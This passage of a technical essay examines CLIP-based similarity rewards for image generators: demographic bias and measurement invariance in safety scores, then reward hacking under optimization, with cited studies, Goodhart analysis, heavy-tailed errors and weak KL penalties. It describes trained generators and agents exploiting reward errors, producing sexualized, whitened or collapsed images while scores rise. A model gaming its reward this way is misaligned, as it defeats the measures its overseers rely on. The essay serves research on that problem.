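Psychologists usually test this with a linear model, which *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) sets out for personality questionnaires. For an image score it would be

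$$f(x)=\tau_g+\lambda_g H+\varepsilon$$

The intercept $\tau_g$ is the average score of harmless images of group g, the loading $\lambda_g$ is how much the score rises per unit of harm, and ε is noise. Invariance requires the same intercept and loading for every group. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

Unequal intercepts bias training when one prompt produces images of several groups. Suppose the prompt "a doctor" yields eight pictures of men and eight of women, all harmless, and a safety reward scores the pictures of women 0.005 lower on average. If the scores also vary within each gender with a standard deviation of 0.005, Group Relative Policy Optimization gives the pictures of men an average advantage of +0.45 and those of women −0.45. Training then makes pictures of female doctors rarer. If the prompt asks for a woman, every image has the same offset,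 so it cancels. Unequal loadings don't cancel, because where a group's loading is low, harm contributes less to the ranking of its images and lighting or style contributes more, so training protects that group less well.

Test designers look for the same fault in individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *FairTree* (2026) gives the example of a question that is harder for women than for men of the same ability. In an embedding-similarity reward, anchor texts correspond to questions. The anchor "A wholesome, PG-rated photo" might match pictures of men better than equally harmless pictures of women. If the other anchors showed no such difference, a designer could drop this one.

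This method can miss a bias that all the questions share. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) explain in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that test designers often use the total score as their measure of ability, and a shared bias affects the total too. Anchors embedded by one CLIP model are likely to share biases, so a reward designer needs a measure of harm from outside the model, such as human labels for nudity.

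### Different averages and different consequences

Comparing two groups' average scores doesn't show whether the score means the same for both groups, a property called invariance. In an invented example, a nudity score averages 0.10 for clothed men and 0.30 for nude men, and it adds a constant offset to every picture of a woman.

| Offset for women | Nude share, men | Nude share, women | Average score, men | Average score, women |
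|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With no offset, the averages differ only because the collection contains more nude women. An offset of 0.02 makes the averages equal but biases the score. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who argued in 1971 that fairness must be judged by the inferences people draw from a test, not by comparing average scores.

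An invariant score can also affect groups unequally. If a platform uses the unbiased score in the example to block every image above 0.2, and the scores vary little around their averages, it blocks 20 percent of the women's pictures and 10 percent of the men's. Whether that is acceptable depends on the policy against nudity and can't be determined from the score's accuracy.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines how filtering by CLIP score affects different groups in a large training dataset. Dataset builders often keep a web image only if its CLIP cosine with its caption exceeds a threshold. The filter for DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, kept the top 30 percent, which meant a cutoff of 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with another. The study found that this filter excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger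 men at higher rates, and favoured data from Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce before filtering. However, the filter measures how well a caption fits its image, not harm, and some groups' images may have worse captions. The study therefore shows that the filter excludes some groups more often, but not that it gives equally good captions unequal scores.

### The safety-checker audit

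The best-known demographic result for a cosine-based safety score comes from *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023). The researchers paid annotators to record the apparent gender, age, skin tone and ethnicity of people in web photographs. They then used the captions of 4,614 of these photographs as prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and checked the generated images with its built-in safety checker, which applies thresholds to CLIP similarities.

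Photographs showing only women accounted for 35.04 percent of the captions but 51.61 percent of the flagged images. Photographs showing only men accounted for 42.26 percent of the captions and 35.48 percent of the flagged images. The rest came mostly from photographs of mixed groups.

These percentages come from small counts. Garcia and colleagues give the total number of flagged images as 36, but their percentages are all multiples of 1/31, so 51.61 percent probably stands for 16 images out of 31. That would mean 16 flags from 1,617 women's captions (1.0 percent) and 11 from 1,950 men's (0.6 percent). If gender made no difference, 16 or more of 31 flags would come from women's captions about 4 percent of the time. The audit also looked at age, skin tone and ethnicity, and with four independent attributes, at least one result this unusual would turn up by chance about one time in six.

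Even a solid difference in flag rates would have two possible explanations, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge. Stable Diffusion may draw more nudity when a caption describes a woman, or the checker may flag women more readily at the same level of nudity. Only the second would violate invariance. The gender labels add uncertainty because they describe the original photographs rather than the generated images. A caption that mentions only "a person" may come from a photograph of a woman but produce a picture of a man. Garcia and colleagues found that neutral captions tended to produce white men.

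To infer bias, someone would have to label the generated images, both flagged and unflagged, for the gender and nudity they show, then compare the checker's scores for men and women at the same level of nudity. Raw cosine scores would reveal a difference with far fewer images than flags would. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both genders, an offset of a fifth of a standard deviation would raise the flag rate from 0.6 to 1.0 percent. Detecting that offset at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power would take about 6,700 images per gender using only flags, but about 400 using raw cosine scores.

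Errors on real photographs make the biased-checker explanation more plausible. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, examined three widely used "not safe for work" (NSFW) detectors. The detectors wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also made more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people. Because these are errors on harmless pictures, they are closer to a test of equal intercepts than the safety-checker audit is, but they concern classifiers in general rather than cosine scores.

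### How CLIP scores faces

Unlike an audit of web photographs, an experiment can change a face's demographic group while keeping everything else constant. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used 18,000 synthetic faces built from 100 starting faces. Each starting face has six versions, one for each combination of race (Asian, Black or white) and gender (man or woman), and each version varies separately in age, smile, lighting and pose. They computed CLIP's cosine similarity between the faces and short texts.

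Photos of Asian women scored significantly higher than those of every other group against a neutral text such as "a photo of a person", and photos of Black men scored significantly lower. All the faces show a person equally well, so this is a difference in intercepts. Hausladen and colleagues removed it by subtracting each photo's cosine with the neutral text from its cosine with a descriptive text, such as "a photo of a friendly person". Scoring with a safety direction involves a similar subtraction between the safe and unsafe anchors, so any offset they share will cancel.

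After the subtraction, frowning Black women still scored lowest on seven of the eight dimensions of social judgement that the texts covered. On four dimensions, including warmth and competence, Black women's scores also rose most steeply as the smile widened. Their competence scores were the lowest of any group when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. If a smile is equally good evidence of warmth on every face, the loadings are unequal, so even metric invariance fails.

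The dimension closest to a safety anchor is negative communion, whose terms in the underlying psychological model include "threatening" and "dishonest". A wider smile lowered similarity to these words for men but raised it for Asian and Black women. A reward that subtracts similarity to "a threatening person" might therefore favour men who smile and penalize Asian and Black women who do, though nobody in this study trained anything on the scores.

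Demographic group was not the largest influence on the score, which differed more between two faces of the same group than between two versions of one face in different groups. Smiling affected the score more than age did, and lighting affected it as much as age. The group patterns were no longer apparent in two collections of real photographs, where expression and lighting vary freely, and Hausladen and colleagues conclude that this variation hid them. Group therefore explains little of the score difference between two arbitrary photographs. Images generated from one prompt are more alike, so small score differences between groups could still affect their ranking. These results come from one version of CLIP, and another version or a different comparison text might reverse a group difference.

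### What optimization does to the people in a picture

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a program optimizes such scores. The rewards they studied were built for image quality rather than safety, and included plain CLIP similarity and three models trained on human preferences: PickScore and HPS, both fine-tuned from CLIP, and ImageReward. The program used noise optimization, with 100 adjustments per image.

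The first experiment used prompts for full-body photographs of men and women of six ethnicities in 35 ordinary situations, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. A separate classifier sorted the images into four levels of NSFW content, and Abdel Magid and colleagues counted everything above the lowest level as NSFW. Optimizing PickScore raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects across three generators. With the generator PixArt-α, the rate rose by 25 points overall.

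The gender gap is probably real, although the classifier might exaggerate it, since Leu and colleagues found that such classifiers flag women too readily. Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured exposed skin, using software that marks which pixels show body, face, hair and clothing. This measure doesn't depend on a judgement about what is indecent, and it showed the share of body skin rising 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

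PickScore thus seems to reward undressing more in pictures of women than in pictures of men. This interaction between group and sexual content resembles an unequal loading, although nobody designed the score to measure sexual content.

The second experiment used prompts that name an occupation but no demographic group, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators seldom draw, say, a Black female doctor from such a prompt, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for a starting noise that produced one. The search had two stages of 200 steps, first with the gender in the prompt and then without it. They ran it for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, though it didn't always succeed. Then they optimized each reward from the noise they found.

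Under HPS, 89.2 percent of the images initially classified as non-white became white, compared with 76.1 percent under ImageReward and 36.2 percent under CLIP. White subjects overwhelmingly stayed white. More than 39 percent of the female subjects became male under ImageReward, and more than 26 percent did under CLIP.

Because the starting images were unusual for their prompts, almost any disturbance to the noise might have returned the generator to its default of a white person. Abdel Magid and colleagues checked this by also minimizing the rewards. The subjects then kept their non-white classifications more often, and under HPS and ImageReward more of the other subjects were reclassified as Black. The direction of the change therefore depends on the reward, not only on disturbing the noise.

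The exact percentages are less certain, because CLIP also did the classifying. Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged the CLIP embeddings of portraits of real people who had reported their own race and gender, and assigned each generated image to the group with the nearest average. A reward built on CLIP could change an image's embedding more than its visible appearance, which is a form of method variance. The researchers did not check the totals against human labels, although their published examples show clear changes in the people depicted. The three rates also aren't a fair way to rank the rewards. The program gave HPS a weight of 5 and CLIP a weight of 0.01, and because the rewards use different scales, it is unclear how strongly each one influenced the images.

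### Scores for matched images

To find out whether the scores themselves favour some groups, Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of matched images, in which the people differ mainly in race and gender. One was the synthetic face collection that Hausladen and colleagues used, and the other two show people in occupations and everyday settings. For each reward, image set and text, they fitted the regression

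$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\varepsilon$$

after scaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a score were indifferent to race and gender, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ would all be close to zero. The interaction $\beta_3$ shows whether the gender gap differs by race.

Many coefficients were significantly different from zero. The largest gender gaps were mostly for texts that named an occupation, which made up an average of 27.4 of the top 30. The effect was weaker in images that also showed uniforms and workplaces, which suggests that the scores rely more on gender when the image contains little other evidence. The matching wasn't perfect, because some images also differed in earrings, facial hair or background.

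HPS and ImageReward ranked white subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for unflattering texts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last. VQAScore is the probability a question-answering model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an image shows the text. It instead ranked white subjects above Black ones for positive texts and below them for negative texts.

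A safety direction subtracts one text from an opposed one, so an advantage for white subjects that is equally large for every text would cancel out. Biases that amount to prejudice would add up instead. If white subjects gain 0.1 on "a trustworthy person" and lose 0.1 on "a threatening person", the subtraction gives them an advantage of 0.2.

### Attractive faces

Preferences about faces also affect these scores. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had made every face, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, where image quality should be about equal, participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. This happened whether they were asked to judge image fidelity or aesthetic preference, but the effect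 was stronger for aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

To see whether reward models had inherited this bias, Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes one at a time in 100 faces, which gave 16,000 images. They correlated the strength of each edit with the reward for the text "a photo of a face". They used plain CLIP as a control because it hasn't been trained on human preferences.

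| Model | Strongest correlation | Next strongest | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (control) | Heavy makeup, −0.33 | Bushy eyebrows, 0.33 | Lipstick, −0.31 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes, −0.39 | Necklace, −0.34 | Bushy eyebrows, 0.32 |
| PickScore | Attractive, 0.64 | Young, 0.56 | Oval face, 0.55 |
| MPS | Attractive, 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 | Chubby, −0.46 |
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive, 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 | Oval face, 0.49 |
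| HPSv3 | Attractive, 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 | Chubby, −0.45 |

Scores correlated most strongly with attractiveness for four of the five preference models, but not for CLIP. Since several of these models started as CLIP, the bias probably came from fine-tuning on human choices. The edits may have changed other features along with attractiveness, but HPSv3's scores also had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels on two collections of real photographs.

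CLIP wasn't neutral either. Its four strongest correlations all point towards more masculine faces, the fourth being 0.28 with "male". Hausladen and colleagues found that Asian women scored highest for a similar text. An offset measured for one text and one set of faces therefore may not hold for another.

When Mannering and colleagues asked PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", optimizing for HPSv2.1 overrode the prompt. They adjusted the starting noise 20 times to raise the score, and a separate model's rating of the faces' attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1. In a smaller test with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

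The gender count may overstate the change. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested three gender classifiers on synthetic faces and found that they misclassified women's faces far more often than men's, particularly faces generated from negative descriptions. Such a classifier could label an unattractive woman as a man at the start and as a woman after optimization made her face more conventional, so the count would include a change of gender that never happened.

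### Where the differences come from

Web data show men and women differently. In the photographs that Garcia and colleagues annotated, 63.6 percent of the people were men and 35.1 percent were women, and 79.7 percent had lighter skin. Women were posing more often than men (42.8 percent compared with 21 percent) and playing sport less often (5.1 percent compared with 26.9 percent). A model trained on such pictures may learn to associate women with being looked at. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) documents misogynistic and pornographic material in a much larger web collection, and reports that the collection's own NSFW labels, which its makers had computed with CLIP, were unreliable. CLIP's original training data are not public, so we can only infer that they had the same faults.

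How rare a group is doesn't fully explain how well CLIP does on it. When Garcia and colleagues used CLIP to find each photograph's caption, the right one was among the top ten results for 63.1 percent of pictures of men and 59.1 percent of pictures of women. But CLIP did slightly better for people with darker skin, the rarer group, than for people with lighter skin. They suggest that captions mention skin colour mainly when it is dark, which makes those captions easier to match. CLIP still did better on pictures of men when the people were covered with black boxes, so part of the difference between men and women comes from the captions and surroundings.

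Some of the bias may also pass from one model to the next. Dataset builders used the original CLIP to filter the web data used to train later versions of CLIP and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. If the original CLIP gave pictures of some groups lower scores, the later models had fewer of those pictures to learn from.

Human preferences add to this. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous website users who had been told to click the image they personally preferred, which could explain why it rewards undressed women. The instructions for ImageReward's annotators stressed fidelity, a match with the prompt and harmlessness, and ImageReward has the weakest attractiveness bias of the five preference models. It still turned three-quarters of the non-white subjects white in the noise experiment, so better instructions may reduce one bias without removing another.

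### Do the scores only mirror real frequencies?

A defender of these scores could say that they reflect real differences between groups. The gender gaps that Abdel Magid and colleagues measured for occupations correlated with American employment statistics. If pictures of women show nudity more often than pictures of men do, a score that reflects this will be more accurate on pictures that are hard to judge.

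The second claim is correct for prediction, and it conflicts with invariance. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe two criteria that the psychologist Richard Darlington compared in 1971. Write ρ for a correlation, G for group, H for harm and S for the score. If the variables are normally distributed, the criteria are

$$\text{equal scores at equal harm: }\rho_{GS}=\rho_{GH}\,\rho_{HS}$$

$$\text{equal harm at equal scores: }\rho_{GS}=\rho_{GH}/\rho_{HS}$$

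Suppose group and harm correlate at 0.2 and the score correlates with harm at 0.5. Invariance then allows a correlation of 0.10 between group and score. But that correlation has to be 0.40 for a given score to imply the same amount of harm in both groups. No score can satisfy both criteria unless it measures harm perfectly or the groups don't differ in harm.

The conflict shrinks as the score improves. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and harm, the two figures are 0.18 and 0.22. Nudity is usually visible, so a good nudity score relies little on gender as a proxy. A large gap in scores between equally clothed men and women suggests that the score measures nudity poorly.

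The scores also don't closely match real-world frequencies. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the rewards scored male faces higher for many occupations in which most workers are women, but not the reverse. HPS ranked white subjects highest for both flattering and unflattering texts, which employment statistics don't explain.

Even a score that faithfully reflected demographic frequencies wouldn't make a generator reproduce them. If 60 percent of an occupation's workers are men and the score favours men for that reason, training doesn't stop at 60 percent, because an image of a man still scores higher than one of a woman. How often women appear nude on the web is also not evidence of whether a particular generated picture shows nudity. Equal harm at equal scores is a reasonable aim for a moderator deciding which images to inspect first, but a training reward should meet the invariance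 criterion.

### Correcting a biased score

Mannering and colleagues proposed a correction that leaves the reward model unchanged. It adjusts each score S according to the predicted attractiveness A of the face:

$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

A program chooses $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimize

$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are independent. They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of preference model and generator, the largest remaining correlation was 0.11.

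A correction for group differences in a safety score should be fitted to images with the same level of harm, so that it removes only the differences that harm doesn't explain. If a generator really does draw women nude more often, making the score fully independent of gender would hide this. The correction also requires a group label for each image, and a classifier that errs more on women's faces would add some of its errors to the reward. Adding a constant for each group can equalize the intercepts, but not the loadings.

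Another approach is to look for the bias inside the encoder, as *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) does. For a reward that is linear in the image embedding, a simpler repair is available. Take m pairs of equally harmful images that differ only in gender, with embeddings $w_k$ for the woman and $u_k$ for the man, and average the differences:

$$d=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m(w_k-u_k)$$

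The average gender offset of any text vector v is then exactly $v\cdot d$. Subtracting from v its component along d makes that offset zero for these pairs:

$$v'=v-\frac{v\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

The same d works for every anchor text used with that encoder. But if v and d overlap because the encoder stores nudity and femininity in similar directions, the repair will also weaken the nudity score. The repair is also not guaranteed to work at other levels of harm, where the average difference may be a different vector.

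### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to have tested a safety direction for measurement invariance, which here means whether equally harmful images of different demographic groups get the same score. The closest evidence concerns a safety checker with fixed thresholds, rewards for quality, and CLIP's responses to words about character.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* is a good candidate for the test because its encoders come from HPSv2, and the HPS reward showed the strongest shift towards white subjects. For prompts that pass as safe, its reward is the plain cosine from those encoders, with no opposed text to cancel an offset. Most of its harmless training prompts are about the number, colour and position of objects, so few people appear in the pictures, which may limit the effect. Its nudity prompts do produce people, and for those the original prompt still counts at full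 weight beside the safety direction. It is not known whether training changed who appears in the pictures.

Part of this question would take little work to answer, because the synthetic faces already exist in matched versions. A researcher could embed them with HPSv2 and multiply the average differences by the safety direction to see whether harmless faces of different groups get different scores. Comparing loadings would require matched images at several levels of undress, with human labels to confirm that the levels are the same for each group. Researchers should also compare scores among images from the same prompt, since training ranks those images against each other.

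## What happens to the score when a system is trained to raise it

A cosine reward could pass every test on ordinary images and still fail in training. Premise 7 requires the score to stay valid for the images a system produces when it is trained to raise that score. Training makes an image more likely if its cosine is high, whether the high cosine comes from the intended attribute or from an error in the score. Errors that raise the score therefore become more common as training goes on.

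*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to compression. A reward reduces a complicated goal to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. Early in training, a high score usually goes with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the reward, and superficial features mostly determine how those outputs score. CLIP compresses heavily. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a typical CLIP embedding contains 512, so many different pictures must share almost the same embedding. CLIP was trained on web pictures, and nothing in that training corrected a high cosine similarity for a picture unlike any of them.

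### Picking the best of 1,000 images

The mildest case needs only random error. Suppose the score U and the true value V, such as how safe an image is, both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.6. Measure both in standard deviations from their means. Images with a score of u then have an average true value of

$$E[V\mid U=u]=0.6\,u$$

The highest score among 1,000 random images averages about 3.24, so the top-scoring image's true value averages only about 0.6 × 3.24 = 1.94.

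| Images to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.92 |

If the score is the sum of the true value and an independent error, a correlation of 0.6 between score and true value means that the true value accounts for 36 percent of the score's variance. The true value also accounts for 36 percent of the highest-scoring image's lead over the average score, and the error accounts for the rest. The score therefore exaggerates the gain, but choosing from more images still improves the result.

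This reassuring conclusion depends on the line 0.6u continuing far beyond ordinary scores. A validation study with 1,000 images contains, on average, fewer than one image that scores above 3.24, so it can measure the correlation well but provide almost no evidence about the images that strong optimization would favour.

### When large errors are not rare enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the gain can disappear if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In their model, the score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of V. If X has a heavy tail and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of images scoring above t approaches the average for all images as t grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which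 holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it.

An approximation shows why. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability of an error above t, and f(t) the density of errors at t. When the tail is nearly flat over the range in which V varies,

$$E[V\mid X+V>t]\approx E[V]+\operatorname{Var}(V)\,\frac{f(t)}{\bar F(t)}$$

The fraction measures how quickly errors larger than t become rarer as t rises. If $\bar F(t)$ falls as 1/t³, the fraction is 3/t. With a variance of 1, images scoring above 10 are then about 0.3 better than average, and images scoring above 100 are only 0.03 better. A better image needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, but slightly smaller errors are hardly more common. For a normal error, the fraction grows with t, so raising the threshold keeps selecting better images.

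A cosine can't exceed 1, so it can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. But they also treat a bounded score as heavy-tailed in practice if it can reach large enough values. In the earlier example of four images from one prompt, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the limit of 1 is about 150 standard deviations above them. The bound alone therefore gives little protection. The shape of the tail has to be measured, and Kwa and colleagues measured it only for two language reward models, where the scores looked mostly light-tailed.

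Light tails aren't enough either if the size of the error depends on the image. In another of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the score's error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of V, yet very high scores come almost entirely from images with V between −1 and 1, because a large error is far more likely than a very high V. Kwa and colleagues say the average of V approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, since images with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given high score, but they are still right that the average stops growing however high the score goes.

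A small change to the example makes the result worse. If the noisy images are those with V between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, and strong optimization gives a worse result than no optimization. This version may be closer to image generation, because an encoder's errors are plausibly largest on distorted images unlike those it was trained on.

### Higher cosines without the requested content

*FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of cosine similarity rising for the wrong reason. They edited photographs with a small network trained separately for each one. In one task, the network changed a face to raise its CLIP similarity to a requested attribute, while another term in the training objective kept the result close to the original. When the request was for sunglasses, the similarity rose from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared.

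They then added a term based on how an image generator's predictions differ between a description of the source and a description of the target. This edit produced visible sunglasses, but its similarity was only 0.271. The face without sunglasses scored 0.085 higher, far more than the usual difference between images from one prompt. A reward that chose between these two edits by cosine would have picked the wrong one.

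That example covers one request for one picture. Across 300 facial edits, the method averaged a similarity of 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the best of its six competitors. It also had the best ImageReward score, which suggests that many edits improved the match with the request, but its HPSv2 score was the second lowest of the seven. The study measured whether edits matched a request, so we can only infer that a generator could also lower an image's similarity to "a weapon" while still drawing one.

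An older experiment by Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues did produce harmful content (*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, 2024). They started from random noise and, without a generator, adjusted the pixels to raise the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the prompt's. To discourage meaningless noise, they penalized rough texture and randomly distorted the image at each step. The results were often recognizable pictures of what the prompt described.

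Some innocuous prompts, including "A beautiful landscape" and "The map of the African continent", produced sexual images. Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged the landscape images from three different starting noises. It also flagged 94 of 100 images produced from the name of one actress. Kazemi and colleagues then compared the embeddings of the landscape prompt and the finished picture with those of 11,913 words. The 20 words nearest to the prompt were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "peaceful", but many of those nearest to the picture were insults or obscenities. Inspecting the words nearest to the prompt would therefore not have revealed the harmful associations that appeared in the optimized picture.

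The safety checker uses CLIP similarities, so it may exaggerate the counts. The counts also depended on CLIP's training data, falling with one open web collection and rising again with another. Kazemi and colleagues warn that these faults may not appear when CLIP is used for purposes other than making images. Inversion shows which images can have a high cosine similarity, but a trained generator can't set pixels freely and may not produce them. Abdel Magid and colleagues provide the nearest evidence from generators, finding that optimizing PickScore made pictures of people more sexual.

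### Training image generators on similarity scores

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, the CLIP-based preference score
- GDino, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
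- HPS and GDino together

Only HPS is an embedding similarity. They followed each run with a set of other measures of beauty, quality and match with the prompt.

Training mostly improved the measures closest to the reward. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of objects and meaning, and the colours became unnaturally strong. The measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on GDino or ORM led the generator to draw simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, and the aesthetic scores fell. All four rewards led to structural faults such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

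To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected and scored 202 pairs of images. Both images in each pair were made from the same prompt, but only one had visible faults.

| Reward | Type | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Faulty image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Embedding similarity | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| GDino | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | Vision-language model | 39 | 149 | 14 |

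HPS did no better than guessing. The other two rewards usually gave both images the same score. The distinction matters under Group Relative Policy Optimization, because a tie doesn't push the model toward either image, while an arbitrary difference in scores pushes it at full strength. But the faults appeared under every reward, so the study doesn't show that embedding similarities are uniquely open to reward hacking.

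The damage also depended on the generator. On WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades, HPS training raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's overall score from 0.278 to 0.359. It lowered the larger model's overall score from 0.469 to 0.451 and its realism score from 0.547 to 0.475. The smaller model may have had more obvious faults that a rough reward could correct. Success with a weak generator is therefore poor evidence that the same reward will work on a strong one.

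*Pref-GRPO* reports a similar result. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, and the reward kept rising while the images collapsed into garish colours at around step 160. In the published comparison, the HPSv2-trained model's GenEval score fell from 62.9 to 59.3. PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, used as independent checks on image quality, all rose slightly, so a developer who used only those three checks would have concluded that training was going well. PickScore and the aesthetic score are both built on CLIP, so they may share the error that training exploited.

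These results are about image quality and how well images match their prompts. Direct evidence about safety rewards is scarce and comes mainly from SafeDiffusion-R1. In that paper, the negative-only CLIP penalty turned images into blurs, but the steering reward reduced detected nudity without a collapse. The steering result is evidence against the claim that a cosine reward must fail under optimization. It doesn't establish premise 7, because it shows that detector scores fell but doesn't compare the reward with human labels before and after training.

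### Rewards for the wrong trajectory

An agent playing a game can accumulate reward errors over many steps. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave agents written instructions and rewarded them by the cosine similarity between an instruction and the agent's recent behaviour. The agents played three games whose own rewards are rare: Montezuma's Revenge, Minigrid (a grid world) and Crafter (a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft). One reward model, Pixl2R, used only the current frame. The other, ELLM-, compared the instruction with changes over the trajectory (the sequence of states and actions).

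Researchers scored matched pairs of trajectories and instructions, then spoiled the pairs by reversing a trajectory, negating an instruction, swapping the order of two tasks or cutting one task out. The spoiled pairs still got high scores. An agent told to "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance" could therefore earn a high reward for doing the maintenance first. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs.

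| Training reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| With a reward for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Agents trained with either cosine reward did worse than agents given no extra reward, although the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were small. A reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which did not depend on the instructions, produced the best results in all three games.

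Huang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of error separately. They built an ideal reward from the true locations of the subgoals. In one version they removed some of the correct rewards (false negatives). In the other they kept every correct reward and added a small one-time reward at wrong locations (false positives). The false positives reduced the final score more than the false negatives did.

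The likely reason is that a false reward draws the agent to the wrong place, while a missed one only withdraws help. The theoretical argument treats the extra reward as an estimate of how much the agent can still earn from its current state. If the estimate never exceeds the true value, a known limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy still holds. A reward for an unfinished task breaks this condition because the agent still has to go back and finish the task. Since the argument concerns an upper limit, it shows that false rewards can slow learning, not that they always will.

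The experiment also produced more false positives than false negatives at the same error rate. A 20 percent false-negative rate removed a fifth of the few correct rewards, while a 20 percent false-positive rate added rewards across a fifth of the map. This imbalance may be realistic, since there are more ways to fail a task than to complete it, but the experiment doesn't show that one false positive does more damage than one false negative.

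The same asymmetry probably applies to a safety reward for an image generator, where a false positive is a harmful image that scores as safe. Training then makes the generator produce more images like it. When a harmless image scores as harmful, training makes such images rarer, so the generator loses some harmless subjects, such as surgery, but this doesn't add harm.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

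The most common defence is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original's. For a trained distribution π and an original distribution π₀,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times this KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that such a penalty can't guarantee a real gain when the error has a heavy tail. Suppose one output in a billion originally has an error of at least 1,000. A model trained to produce such outputs once in every thousand attempts raises its average reward by about 1 or more, at a divergence of only 0.013. If the tail falls as 1/t³, errors of at least 100,000 originally occur once in 10¹⁵ outputs. Producing those once in 10,000 attempts adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a divergence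 of only 0.0024. The model can therefore earn more reward at a smaller penalty while its ordinary outputs hardly change.

Cosines can't reach such values, but a bounded reward can still go wrong if the penalty is too weak. The distribution that maximizes the penalized objective is

$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

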